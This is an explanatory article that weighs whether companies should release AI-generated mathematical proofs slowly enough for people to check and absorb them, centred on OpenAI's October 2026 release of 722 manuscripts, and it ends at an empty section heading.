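# Whether to Release AI-Generated Mathematics Slowly Enough for People to Check and Understand It

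## How a new proof becomes shared mathematical knowledge

Slow release, or pacing, is a proposal that companies publish mathematical results more slowly than their artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce them, so that people can keep up with checking and understanding them. Until recently nobody needed such a proposal, because a person had to find each new proof and could usually explain it. AI systems can now prove theorems faster than mathematicians can read the proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released 722 mathematics papers together, by the count in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning to check proofs by computer. Whether companies should delay results like these depends partly on what readers do with a new proof and how long that takes.

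A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone has proposed as true without proving it. A proof derives the statement step by step from accepted assumptions, and a statement with a proof is called a theorem. Authors usually post a new proof online as a preprint, a paper that no journal has reviewed yet. They also send it to a journal, whose editors ask a few specialists, called referees, to check it for errors and advise on publication. Referees are mostly volunteers and get little credit for the work.

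Referees check proofs less strictly than an outsider might expect. Papers in some fields now routinely run past a hundred pages, and according to Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, referees do not always read line by line except for the most prominent results. Otherwise, experienced readers rely on what Klowden and Tao call "smell": whether the argument has a clear strategy, where its hard part is, and whether it resembles arguments that have worked before. This is partly justified because, although one wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation, a reader who knows what each part of an argument is for can often repair the error.

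### Generation, verification and absorption

Tao's essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) grew out of a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. In it, he asks what mathematicians want when they say they want to solve problems. He gives five answers, each correcting a fault in the one before.

The first answer is to solve as many unsolved problems as possible. If that goal is taken literally, wrong solutions count, and mathematicians already receive these regularly by email. Tao therefore adds that somebody must verify the solutions. Even then, the goal can be met without understanding, because a computer can certify a long proof that nobody understands, including the person who prompted the AI system to write it. Tao's example is a public database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. By August 2026 it held dozens of AI-generated proofs,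 including a substantial number that no expert had volunteered to vouch for. Some of the people who submitted proofs said they were not qualified to judge them.

The third answer requires that the results be clear enough for other mathematicians to understand. The fourth requires that those mathematicians digest and accept them, which in practice means using them in their own research. The fifth and last requires that the results enter the definitive theory of the field. Tao calls this step canonicalization. Mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one, connect it to related results and teach it from textbooks. Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable step.

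These goals involve three kinds of work. Generation is producing a proof. Verification is establishing that the proof is correct, by human reading or by computer. In absorption, which covers the last three goals, people come to understand the proof, explain it, simplify it and use its ideas.

In the past, someone who solved a hard problem had usually invented a technique along the way, which other researchers took up and students learned. The number of solved problems was therefore a tolerable proxy for the health of the subject. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) makes the same point about publication, which for three centuries simultaneously announced a result, identified its contributors and demonstrated that somebody understood it. These links held because the solver was a person. When AI generates the proofs, the number of solved problems can rise without any gain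 in technique or understanding. Faster generation also doesn't increase the supply of expert attention that the later stages need, so Tao expects a backlog at each of them: proofs waiting for verification, verified proofs waiting for a readable account, and published proofs waiting for someone to work them into the theory.

An extreme case came three weeks after the essay's date, on September 8, 2026, when OpenAI announced a 166-page proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. Gamburd reports that some ten thousand AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours and that 616,000 lines of computer-checked code certified it. He also reports that, at the time of writing, nobody had publicly said they had read all of it.

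Better writing by AI systems would help, and Tao expects it to come. But Tao also thinks a proof can be too slickly written. Human authors leave traces of difficulty, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, that show a reader where to slow down. The evidence for this is mostly personal (as a young man Tao learned a great deal by fighting through Jean Bourgain's notoriously hard papers), and an AI system could plausibly mark the hard steps on request. Tao draws a stricter rule of thumb from the whole analysis: authors who cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on their result should not publish it, and a proof that no human can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it.

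### What Lean does

Mathematicians who verify proofs by computer most often use Lean, an open-source programming language and proof assistant. A person or an AI model writes a theorem's statement and proof in Lean's language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. Users therefore need to trust little besides the kernel. If it is sound, it will reject a faulty step, even in a proof from an unreliable AI model. The kernel of HOL Light, an older proof assistant built on the same principle, is only a few hundred lines long, so specialists can examine it closely.

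The statement and the proof are separate pieces of code, and the difference matters. Xena gives this attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

Someone could miscode Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean by stating that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean would accept this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it will pass. A successful check shows that the statement is proved as coded, and people still have to confirm that the code matches the theorem they intended.

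Lean can verify a proof well before people have absorbed it. The mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about a difficult proof of his own, and a team led by Johan Commelin formalized it by rewriting it as code that Lean could check. The work took about 18 months, from 2020 to 2022. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team verified the argument with only minor corrections, and even simplified it, "without fully understanding the proof." The work did aid understanding, since Scholze described Lean as an assistant for finding a way through the jungle of the proof.

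### Theorems or understanding

Hardly anyone would dispute the first two of Tao's goals. The other three assume that a theorem nobody understands falls short of the purpose of mathematics. Here Tao draws on Thurston's classic 1994 essay, *On proof and progress in mathematics*, which argued that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that theorems and proofs serve that end. Part of Thurston's evidence was the controversy over Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof of the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Their proof relied on a massive computer calculation. Thurston thought the critics wanted to know why the theorem was true, rather than doubting that it was.

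Thurston also wrote that mathematical knowledge is kept mostly in people, with papers in a supporting role. As a graduate student, he found that experts relied on facts with no known written source and knew that some published theorems were false. He concluded that even if one person could prove every theorem on the path ahead, the theorems "are wasted if nobody else learns them."

He estimates that one specialist can often explain the solution of a significant problem to another in the same subfield in minutes. Explaining it to a group of specialists in a talk takes an hour, and reading it in a 15- or 20-page paper takes them a few hours or perhaps days. Outside the subfield, most of the audience at an average talk gets little from it. People therefore learn a proof quickly when they share the author's background and can ask questions. If no person can present an AI-generated proof, readers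 have only the paper, which is the slowest of these ways to learn it.

On the opposing view, a true theorem has value no matter who understands it. Thurston held something close to this view during his early work on foliations, a branch of geometry, when he supposed that people wanted a stock of proven theorems to apply to further questions. He later called that "only one part of the story," though it may be a large part. As Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FormaTheoria*, the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, supports work in number theory, geometry and combinatorics. A number theorist who uses the list needs it to be complete but does not need to have read the proof. Thurston also observed that mathematicians need not fully read the papers they cite.

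Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article on rigor had provoked Thurston's essay, replied in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*. They wrote that Thurston might get enough understanding through informal channels, but that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about generalizing to the needs of others. They emphasized reliability, for which they thought mathematics had far better tools than other sciences. This is a good argument that a reliable theorem helps people who cannot reconstruct it, but it does not establish that a theorem nobody can reconstruct is worth as much.

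The two views disagree about a theorem that a computer has verified but no person has understood, though they hardly differ over one that a few specialists understand and everyone else cites. If the computer-verified theorem already has most of its value before anyone understands it, a company that holds it back is withholding something useful. But if the value begins when people learn it, slowing its release to the speed at which people can read it does much less harm.

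### How long two famous proofs took

The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 percent. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998, and the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, invited Hales to submit it. The submission contained 250 pages of argument and more than 3 gigabytes of computer code and data, according to the magazine Plus. Avigad writes in *The Mechanization of Mathematics* that more than four years passed before the referees began their work in earnest, and that they warned they did not have the resources to vouch for the code. According to Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, the review continued until the referees "became exhausted and quit," and the full proof did not appear until nearly eight years after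 submission. The twelve referees had checked many individual claims, found them essentially correct every time, and become strongly convinced of the approach, but they never certified the whole proof.

When the *Annals of Mathematics* published the proof, its editors also issued a rule on computer-assisted proofs, which is still on the journal's *Editorial Board* page. The journal will consider such proofs for "exceptionally important" theorems. Referees check the human part, which reduces the problem to one a computer can handle, as they would any other proof. They don't have to check the computer part line by line, and can instead examine how the authors guarded against error, for example through code that readers can easily inspect or through repeated calculations. The journal prints the human part and keeps the code and its output online. The editors thus accept theorems even if nobody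 has read everything behind them, but they assume that people can read and judge the strategy.

Hales wanted more certainty. In January 2003 he announced a project to write a formal proof, in which a computer checks every step, and an international team finished it in 2014 after roughly 20 work-years. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, report that they corrected hundreds of small errors. They had reworked the argument so heavily that they could not say that the original version was free of error.

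The formal proof was finished sixteen years after the announcement. Most of that time is better evidence of slow verification than of slow absorption, because people could follow the strategy early on. But the work of verifying the proof also helped people absorb it. Every week, Hales asked himself whether revising the mathematics or formalizing the existing version would advance the project more, and until shortly before the end he always decided on revision. The revisions produced a shorter proof, based on a better way of dividing up space, and a book that explains it.

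Absorption is easier to see in the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the pieces into which all finite groups break down. There are 18 infinite families of them and 26 exceptions. The original proof that this list is complete covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Daniel Gorenstein, a leader of the effort, wrote that the proof was complete in February 1981. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) calls that announcement premature. The proof still lacked the case of the quasithin groups, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith did not settle until 2004, in a two-volume work. Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon later supplied another omitted case.

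Group theorists have been rewriting the scattered proof of the classification of finite simple groups as one coherent account, an example of what Tao calls canonicalization. By January 2025 they had published ten of a predicted twelve volumes, according to *Classifying the groups of order pq in Lean* (2025). The note also called a formal proof of the classification "far out of reach." A human team took six years to formalize just one early ingredient, the theorem of Walter Feit and John Thompson on groups of odd order.

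In October 2026 the company Axiom released a formal proof of the whole classification. Its staff had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean. They found 34 noteworthy points where the published record needed repair, the most substantial in the Unbalanced Group Theorem. People still had some checking to do. In November, Xena reported that its author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked how the code defines the 26 exceptional groups. The second-generation rewriting is slower. In August 2026, 45 years after Gorenstein's announcement, Nie and colleagues still described it as a major undertaking in progress.

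## OpenAI's mass release of October 2026

OpenAI published its models' mathematics in increasingly large batches during 2026. In May it released a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can lie one unit apart. It released ten more results in August, each of which solved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The Navier–Stokes proof followed on September 8. On September 21 the company announced that a model it had begun training on August 28 had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. It gave no proofs, so nobody outside the company could check the claim.

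On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts at once on GitHub, a code-hosting website. The manuscripts came from an unreleased internal model. In the accompanying announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said it had drawn on recommendations from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study who advise AI companies. It also promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI-generated results, with details to come later.

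### What the release contained

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups. Most accounts call these 372 problems, which is roughly right, although some groups cover several. Group 102, for example, contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the answers to hard problems, along with separate papers on related questions. That group is listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results in computer science, combinatorics and logic on the website of the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow. Another group in the catalogue proves that five colors are not enough to color the plane so that any two points one unit apart have different colors. Others reduce the number of operations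 known to be sufficient for multiplying large matrices and give a 21-move win at Snaky, a relative of tic-tac-toe.

According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved and another 27 percent (about 100) as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the 372 are counterexamples, which can be easier to check because a reader mainly has to confirm that the example works. Most of the others are general proofs.

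OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly nine in ten led to nothing in the release. Leech and colleagues contrast this with the 45 percent success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement, though the longer list may have contained harder problems. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate, the training or the procedure that produced the proofs. The total of 4,000 partly addresses the first complaint, but it doesn't show which kinds of problem the model fails to solve. On procedure, OpenAI published prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten of the proofs.

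Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot service. Leech and colleagues put that very roughly at $100 to $1,000. A specialist who spends two weeks reading one manuscript costs a university more than that. Generation is now cheap enough that cost hardly limits the size of the next batch, and OpenAI has already signaled further releases, according to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

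In the first days, about 42 percent of the manuscripts in the release (not of the 372 problems) came with complete Lean proofs. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of an article in The Verge, reports that OpenAI had formalized the main results of 300 of the 719 manuscripts left after the first withdrawals. The other 419 had no complete computer check, and OpenAI warned in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." The company said it would add more formal proofs as it obtained them. As of October 10, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that the formalized statements matched the original problems.

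OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7, less than 24 hours after posting them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. At least one of the three dealt with a test case of the Hodge conjecture, one of seven problems that carry a million-dollar Millennium Prize. By October 10 the company had also repaired 14 other manuscripts. The withdrawn and repaired manuscripts make up 17 of the 722, or a little over 2 percent, and Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. The true share of faulty manuscripts could be much higher, because hardly anyone can have read more than a few of them in four days.

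### No zeros beyond 7/8

The result that drew the most astonishment concerns the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are spread out. The function takes a complex number s, which has a real part and an imaginary part. When the real part is above 1, its value is the infinite sum

1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and a standard method extends the function to nearly all other values of s. A zero is an input at which the function equals 0.

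The zeros matter because they appear in a formula, found by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, that gives the number of primes below x as a smooth estimate plus a series of wave-like corrections, one for each zero. The size of each correction grows roughly like x raised to the real part of its zero. A zero with real part close to 1 could therefore make the number of primes differ from the estimate by much more than a zero with real part 1/2 does.

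All the zeros in question lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, still unproved when OpenAI published its results, is that they all lie on the center line, where the real part is 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from narrow regions along the edges of the strip. These regions get thinner as the imaginary part grows, so mathematicians could not rule out a zero with real part 0.999999 and a very large imaginary part.

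In a 199-page manuscript, OpenAI's model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Zeros in the critical strip are symmetric about its center line, so none there have real part below 1/8 either, and the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. There are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰. Ignoring factors that grow more slowly, the theorem limits the error in the smooth estimate of that count to about 10⁷⁰, while the Riemann hypothesis would give a much stronger limit of about 10⁴⁰. Earlier methods had not limited the error in counting primes up to x to any power of x with a fixed exponent below 1.

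The same proof covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that track primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. It therefore rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros of these functions extremely close to 1. Number theorists had never been able to exclude them and had to allow for them in many theorems, so many results that depended on an unproved assumption now hold without it. The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, called the theorem a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

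There is good reason to believe the proof. Its main theorem takes nine lines to state in Lean and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, so a specialist can check fairly easily that the code states the intended theorem. An outsider has also repeated the computer check. Understanding the proof, however, requires working through an argument about ten times as long as the papers in Thurston's estimate of reading times. Experts can start with the manuscript's new sieve, a method for sifting whole numbers by their divisors, and with its description of its contribution as making two existing comparison methods work together.

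### Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure to determine whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such procedure exists. Any algorithm will give a wrong answer, or none, for some equations, so mathematicians call the problem undecidable.

The corresponding question for fractions was still open in 2026. The 1970 theorem doesn't settle it, because an equation such as 2x = 1 can have a solution in fractions but none in whole numbers. Some equations have both kinds of solution, such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the solutions x = 3, y = 5 and x = 129/100, y = 383/1000.

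One natural strategy was to find an equation with a parameter t that has a solution in fractions exactly when t is a whole number. Adding a copy of this equation for each unknown, with the unknown in place of t, would turn any problem about whole numbers into a problem about fractions. An algorithm for fractions would then also solve Hilbert's original problem, which is impossible, so no algorithm for fractions could exist. But nobody could find such an equation. According to Leech and colleagues, the 62-page manuscript in OpenAI's release proves undecidability without one.

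That proof depends on two other new manuscripts in the same release. One is about elliptic curves, a family of cubic curves that includes y² = x³ − 2. The other is about modularity, a broader form of the link between such curves and highly symmetric functions that Andrew Wiles used to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. On October 10 Leech and colleagues still described both as unconfirmed. Anyone who wants to verify the theorem by reading has to check all three papers, and an error in either supporting paper could invalidate the main proof, much as the sign error of October 7 invalidated two dependent manuscripts. Human authors would often have circulated the supporting papers first, giving specialists some time to study them before the proof of the famous theorem appeared.

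### How mathematicians reacted

Two days after the release, the blog Proofs and Prompts began publishing short responses from mathematicians in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Contributors gave their names but not their affiliations or career stages. Tim Santens wrote that the zeta result had seemed "complete science fiction." Xiaolei Wu opened a PDF that several people had sent and found nearly all the major open problems in group theory on the list, including one Wu had tried many times with ChatGPT. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes the number theorist Alex Kontorovich as saying that for a human "it would be an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked."

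Roman Sauer was surprised to find a favorite technique, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as possible. The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative and concluded that mathematicians should expand their idea of what they do, because limiting themselves to work that still looks distinctively human would leave them with a shrinking role. The episode also shows that readers can understand an AI-generated proof quickly when they already know its central idea, since Sauer saw within days what someone from another field might need weeks to find.

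Others objected to the way OpenAI had released the work. In the same collection, Henry Wilton described open problems as a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries, which gave them long-term goals and a way to measure progress. Wilton called the release "a tsunami that we have no time to prepare for." Wilton also criticized OpenAI for breaking with custom by naming no human authors, not submitting the papers to journals, and not explaining how it chose the problems. Releasing papers more slowly would address the timing, but not necessarily the other complaints.

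Nicholas Williams expected that digesting the results would take a while, and he was sad that solving problems would no longer set mathematicians apart. Henry Bradford worried most about whether bright young people would still have reason to train for years.

A group called the Association for Human Mathematics went further and condemned the release, saying in a statement, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) criticized that sentence, asking readers to imagine the English mathematician G. H. Hardy saying something similar to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught mathematician who sent him pages of strange new identities. The comparison is a good argument against the idea that mathematics must be requested, but a weaker defense of releasing 722 papers at once, because Hardy could write back to Ramanujan and ask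 how he had found his results, while outsiders cannot run the model that produced OpenAI's.

Aaronson also argued that people still need to understand the ideas. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but said that if the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372, they would find many things to do with them, some practical. Aaronson added that this reason does not hold for anyone who is happy to let AI models understand and apply the ideas as well.

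Klainerman, who works on the mathematics of black holes, wrote that the claims had shaken the mathematical community "to its core," but denied that they made mathematicians obsolete. Klainerman gave an example from algebra. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula built from roots solves equations of degree five or higher. Évariste Galois then showed how the symmetries of an equation's solutions determine whether such a formula exists. Mathematicians have mostly forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's ideas became fundamental to the subject. The example is a good reason to value the later, deeper account above the first proof, but not to hold the first proof back, since Galois was working after Abel had published.

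It is hard to know how typical these views are. According to Signal Desk, The Verge heard from more than three dozen mathematicians, who used words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal". The contributors to Proofs and Prompts volunteered their views within days, while many were still in shock. Later in October, the mathematician Hagen (2026) invited longer answers in *Informal questionnaire for researchers* and asked respondents about their position in the profession, but said it was not a rigorous survey. One commenter replied that multiple-choice data would be more useful, because nobody knew what mathematicians outside the vocal few thought.

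### How much people had absorbed by late October

The best measure of how well people have absorbed the manuscripts is what they have done with them. By that measure, the zeta result was well ahead of most of the release. Calegari posted a digest of some of the new results on October 8. On October 19, thirteen days after the release, Tao published a sketch of the proof that Siegel zeros do not exist, and other mathematicians discussed it in the comments. The next day he set his readers the experimental challenge of using AI to explore arguments that rule out such zeros. Some mathematicians had also begun to build on the theorem.

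Within only two weeks, the release's most famous theorem had a formal proof, an independent repeat of the computer check, and a sketch of one major consequence by one of the best-known mathematicians alive. This was close to a best case, because the zeta function is central to number theory, many experts already knew the methods that the proof combines, and the result was famous enough for them to drop other work. A result on the average sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions, one of the titles on the computer science list, has far fewer potential readers.

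Some of the manuscripts were hard to read even for specialists. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee described a senior colleague who found one of his favorite problems on the list and tried to read the solution. He told her that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin." Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, about the results, and its response described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination." That is weak evidence of a mistake, because Lee names neither the result nor a specific error. The colleague's experience is better evidence, but it suggests that the paper was badly written, not that its mathematics was wrong. Wilton independently found on a first look that the write-ups varied wildly in quality.

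Volunteers have started to fix the writing. On October 24, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, announced a public repository where anyone, from students to professors, can help improve OpenAI's manuscripts. They explained that the originals can be difficult to understand and their citations can be incomplete, and they asked for reviewers in each field. Authors normally do this work before they publish, partly because referees and colleagues press them to. Here, unpaid readers are doing it after publication, though they may learn a lot in the process, as Hales's team did with the Kepler conjecture.

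Reading all 722 manuscripts at a week each would take one person about fourteen years. Mathematics has many thousands of researchers, but few of them can read any particular manuscript, and the same specialists are in demand for many. Wilton cared about at least thirteen of the solved problems and had not looked at any of them in detail two or three days after the release. Wilton expected that checking those proofs and trying to digest them would take months.

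## The case for releasing results slowly

Wilton's months of reading suggest a remedy. OpenAI could have released the October manuscripts gradually, about as fast as specialists can read them. Hardly anyone seems to have asked for that. Slow release has no manifesto or well-known advocate, although someone may have suggested it in a little-noticed comment thread or podcast. Several people have said things that sound like it.

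Tao comes closest to calling for slow release, with his rule that authors should not publish a result unless they can give an expert-level talk on it. A company that followed this rule would have had to hold back almost everything in the October release until somebody had learned the proofs. But Tao offered the rule in August, in a commentary on recommendations to individual mathematicians, and he did not suggest that companies should stockpile proofs and release them on a schedule. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying, "I wish we had more time to do this slowly," but he was talking about overhauling mathematical culture, which he wanted done by the end of the year.

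In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, criticizes the "frantic race for publication" among mathematicians, which concerns how people compete with one another. Aaronson favors pacing AI progress as a whole because of the danger to civilization. In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, tasmin calls for a moratorium on asking language models to prove new theorems until mathematicians agree on norms. A moratorium would stop the generation of proofs, whereas slow release would let a company keep generating them and delay only their publication.

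AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to release significant results "as soon as possible." AGMAI wrote it after more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians, and reports that "a clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations. A plurality can fall well short of a majority, so some of the other respondents may have preferred a slower pace. AGMAI does allow companies time to search the literature, rewrite a proof in conventional style and, where possible, formalize it, but this delay ends when the paper is ready, no matter how many other papers are still unread.

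OpenAI may have considered releasing its results in stages. On September 21, it wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its model's pace had led to internal discussions about how best to inform mathematicians, so as to "prepare and adapt the field." Fifteen days later it posted 722 manuscripts at once.

### The argument in steps

Nobody seems to have written down the argument for slow release in one place, but its parts are in circulation. Put together, they make four premises and a conclusion:

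1. AI systems may produce decades' worth of mathematics in months.
2. The people who can read it are scarce, and a new one takes years to train.
3. A flood of results would drive some of these people out of the subject or leave much of the work unread.
4. Expertise that a field has lost is hard to rebuild.
5. Companies should therefore release results no faster than people can read them.

Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, lists the results that AI models produced in July 2026. On July 10, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks. On July 20, an Anthropic employee tweeted that one of the company's Claude models had found a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. Before the end of the month, other tweets reported the refutation of two more conjectures, one 30 years old and the other 153. One observer,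 Vik Korrapati, wrote of "tweets where decades happen," adapting a line usually credited to Lenin.

The share of important open problems that a release settles is a slightly better measure of how much mathematics it contains than the age of those problems. Age is a poor measure because many old problems go for years with hardly anyone working on them. Leech and colleagues count apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems, as ranked by AI models, in OpenAI's October manuscripts. If mathematicians would otherwise have settled between three and nine of those a year, the release contained ten to thirty years of solutions. The human rate is a guess, and the ranking is not the profession's own, but "decades" is at least the right order of magnitude.

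AI may produce decades' worth of answers, but people used to get other things along with the answers. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) gives an example. Cohn had tried for many years to solve a problem about packing spheres before Maryna Viazovska solved it and won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Her solution opened up lines of work that Cohn and others could join, and Cohn counts that as a net win for everyone, including the people she had beaten. If an AI model had proved the same theorem in a form that nobody could follow, the problem would still have been solved, but Cohn would have had no new work to join. So the premise is plausible if "mathematics" means generating proofs, but false if it includes what people do with a proof afterwards. The reason to release results slowly is this gap between generating proofs and making use of them.

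### Too few readers

In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) describe a system they built that searches research papers for open questions and tries to answer them with OpenAI's models. The method isn't tied to one subject, but the shortage of readers led them to keep to Banach space theory, a branch of analysis that studies infinite-dimensional spaces. Checking the output required someone who knew the definitions, the cited results and the relevant literature, and this was the field they knew.

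According to Cohn, the number of readers can't grow quickly, because nobody comes to understand mathematics deeply by being told it. Students have to question the ideas and rebuild them, even with a good teacher, and so do experts facing a new proof. Even after an author has done a "shockingly large" amount of work to document a discovery, the community has to work enormously hard to master it. Cohn adds that AI-generated proofs are often cryptic and needlessly complicated, so going through one carefully can be slow and very unpleasant.

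Few readers could be better prepared for OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture than the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for most of her career. On the evening of the release she sent her husband, Aaronson, text messages about it. The paper introduced a bizarre new code (a way of storing information with built-in redundancy), cited earlier work without explaining why it applied, and was so badly written that she called it "impossible to read it without AI help." She did make progress with that help. When she asked Astra, another OpenAI model, what one component of the proof was supposed to guarantee, it assembled an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. Her messages support the premise that human readers are scarce, but they also suggest that good tools may make readers faster, which matters for any release schedule.

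In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, a student essay from spring 2026, Panidapu calls a growing backlog of proofs "proof indigestion" and points out that working mathematicians have to take time from their own research to digest AI-generated proofs.

### What a flood would do

The claim that a flood of results drives people out of mathematics rests mainly on anecdotes. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), the computer scientist Amit Sahai remembers fellow undergraduates who could understand the same ideas as the top students but needed much longer. They could have learned the material, but almost all of them eventually gave up on research because of the pace. Sahai expects AI to put every mathematician in their position. Thurston described something similar from the 1970s, when he proved so many theorems about foliations so quickly that people advised students to stay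 out of the field. It emptied, although many good questions remained. But Sahai's title is a call for more readers, not for a slower supply of results, and neither story involves results that someone could have held back without losing much. Surveys of young mathematicians are better evidence on whether people would leave, and they belong in the discussion of training.

The other possibility is that people stay and the work goes unread. Two releases in 2026 allow a rough comparison. In May, OpenAI released a single result, its disproof of the unit-distance conjecture. Within a week, human researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In October, 372 groups of results came out together, and Aaronson wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood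 almost none of the proofs.

That is suggestive, but the comparison is unfair because it sets a day against a week, and the May result came with written remarks by mathematicians who had already studied it. The zeta theorem also had serious readers within two weeks in October, despite the 371 other groups. Famous results probably get attention at any pace. If slow release affects what people read, it likely matters most for moderately important results. One of these would be the biggest news of the month in its field if it came out alone, but people may never open it if it comes out with hundreds of others.

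Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote in a blog post about the Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement on AI and mathematics, that his greatest worry was the "possible destruction of mathematical culture." According to The Decoder's summary, he fears that fewer people will spend the years it takes to develop deep expertise. In ten or twenty years, mathematics could then have a vastly larger literature that no group of people really understands. The proofs would still be correct and on record, but there would no longer be people who could explain them to one another, and in Thurston's view those people hold most of what mathematicians know.

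Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral researcher in India, expresses the same fear in *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Sadhukhan is excited by what AI may bring within reach, but afraid that brilliant results will accumulate while fewer people have the motivation, opportunity or ability to understand them.

If this fear came true, the lost expertise would also be hard to rebuild, because young mathematicians learn much from older ones that no paper records, as Thurston did when he was a student. If a field lost everyone who knew it, a later generation would have to work it out again from the papers, perhaps with AI models as teachers. Nobody has tried that on a whole field, so it may be easier than it sounds, but it would be risky to let the expertise disappear before finding out.

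Gowers's argument does not commit him to slow release. Aaronson notes that he belongs to AGMAI, which asked for results as soon as possible. In Gowers's account, the damage comes from people giving up the long training, and the rapid publication of results is only one reason they might do so. His own experience suggests another. Twice, GPT-5.6 Pro solved at its first attempt a problem on which he had spent considerable time, and he wrote that it was "not particularly pleasant to have the rug pulled out." GPT-5.6 Pro is a commercial model, so he would have had the same experience even if OpenAI had withheld every result from its unreleased models. The argument for slow release requires the speed of release itself to discourage people, beyond the discouragement of knowing that a machine can do the work, and so far the evidence for that is thin.

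### Four ways to set the pace

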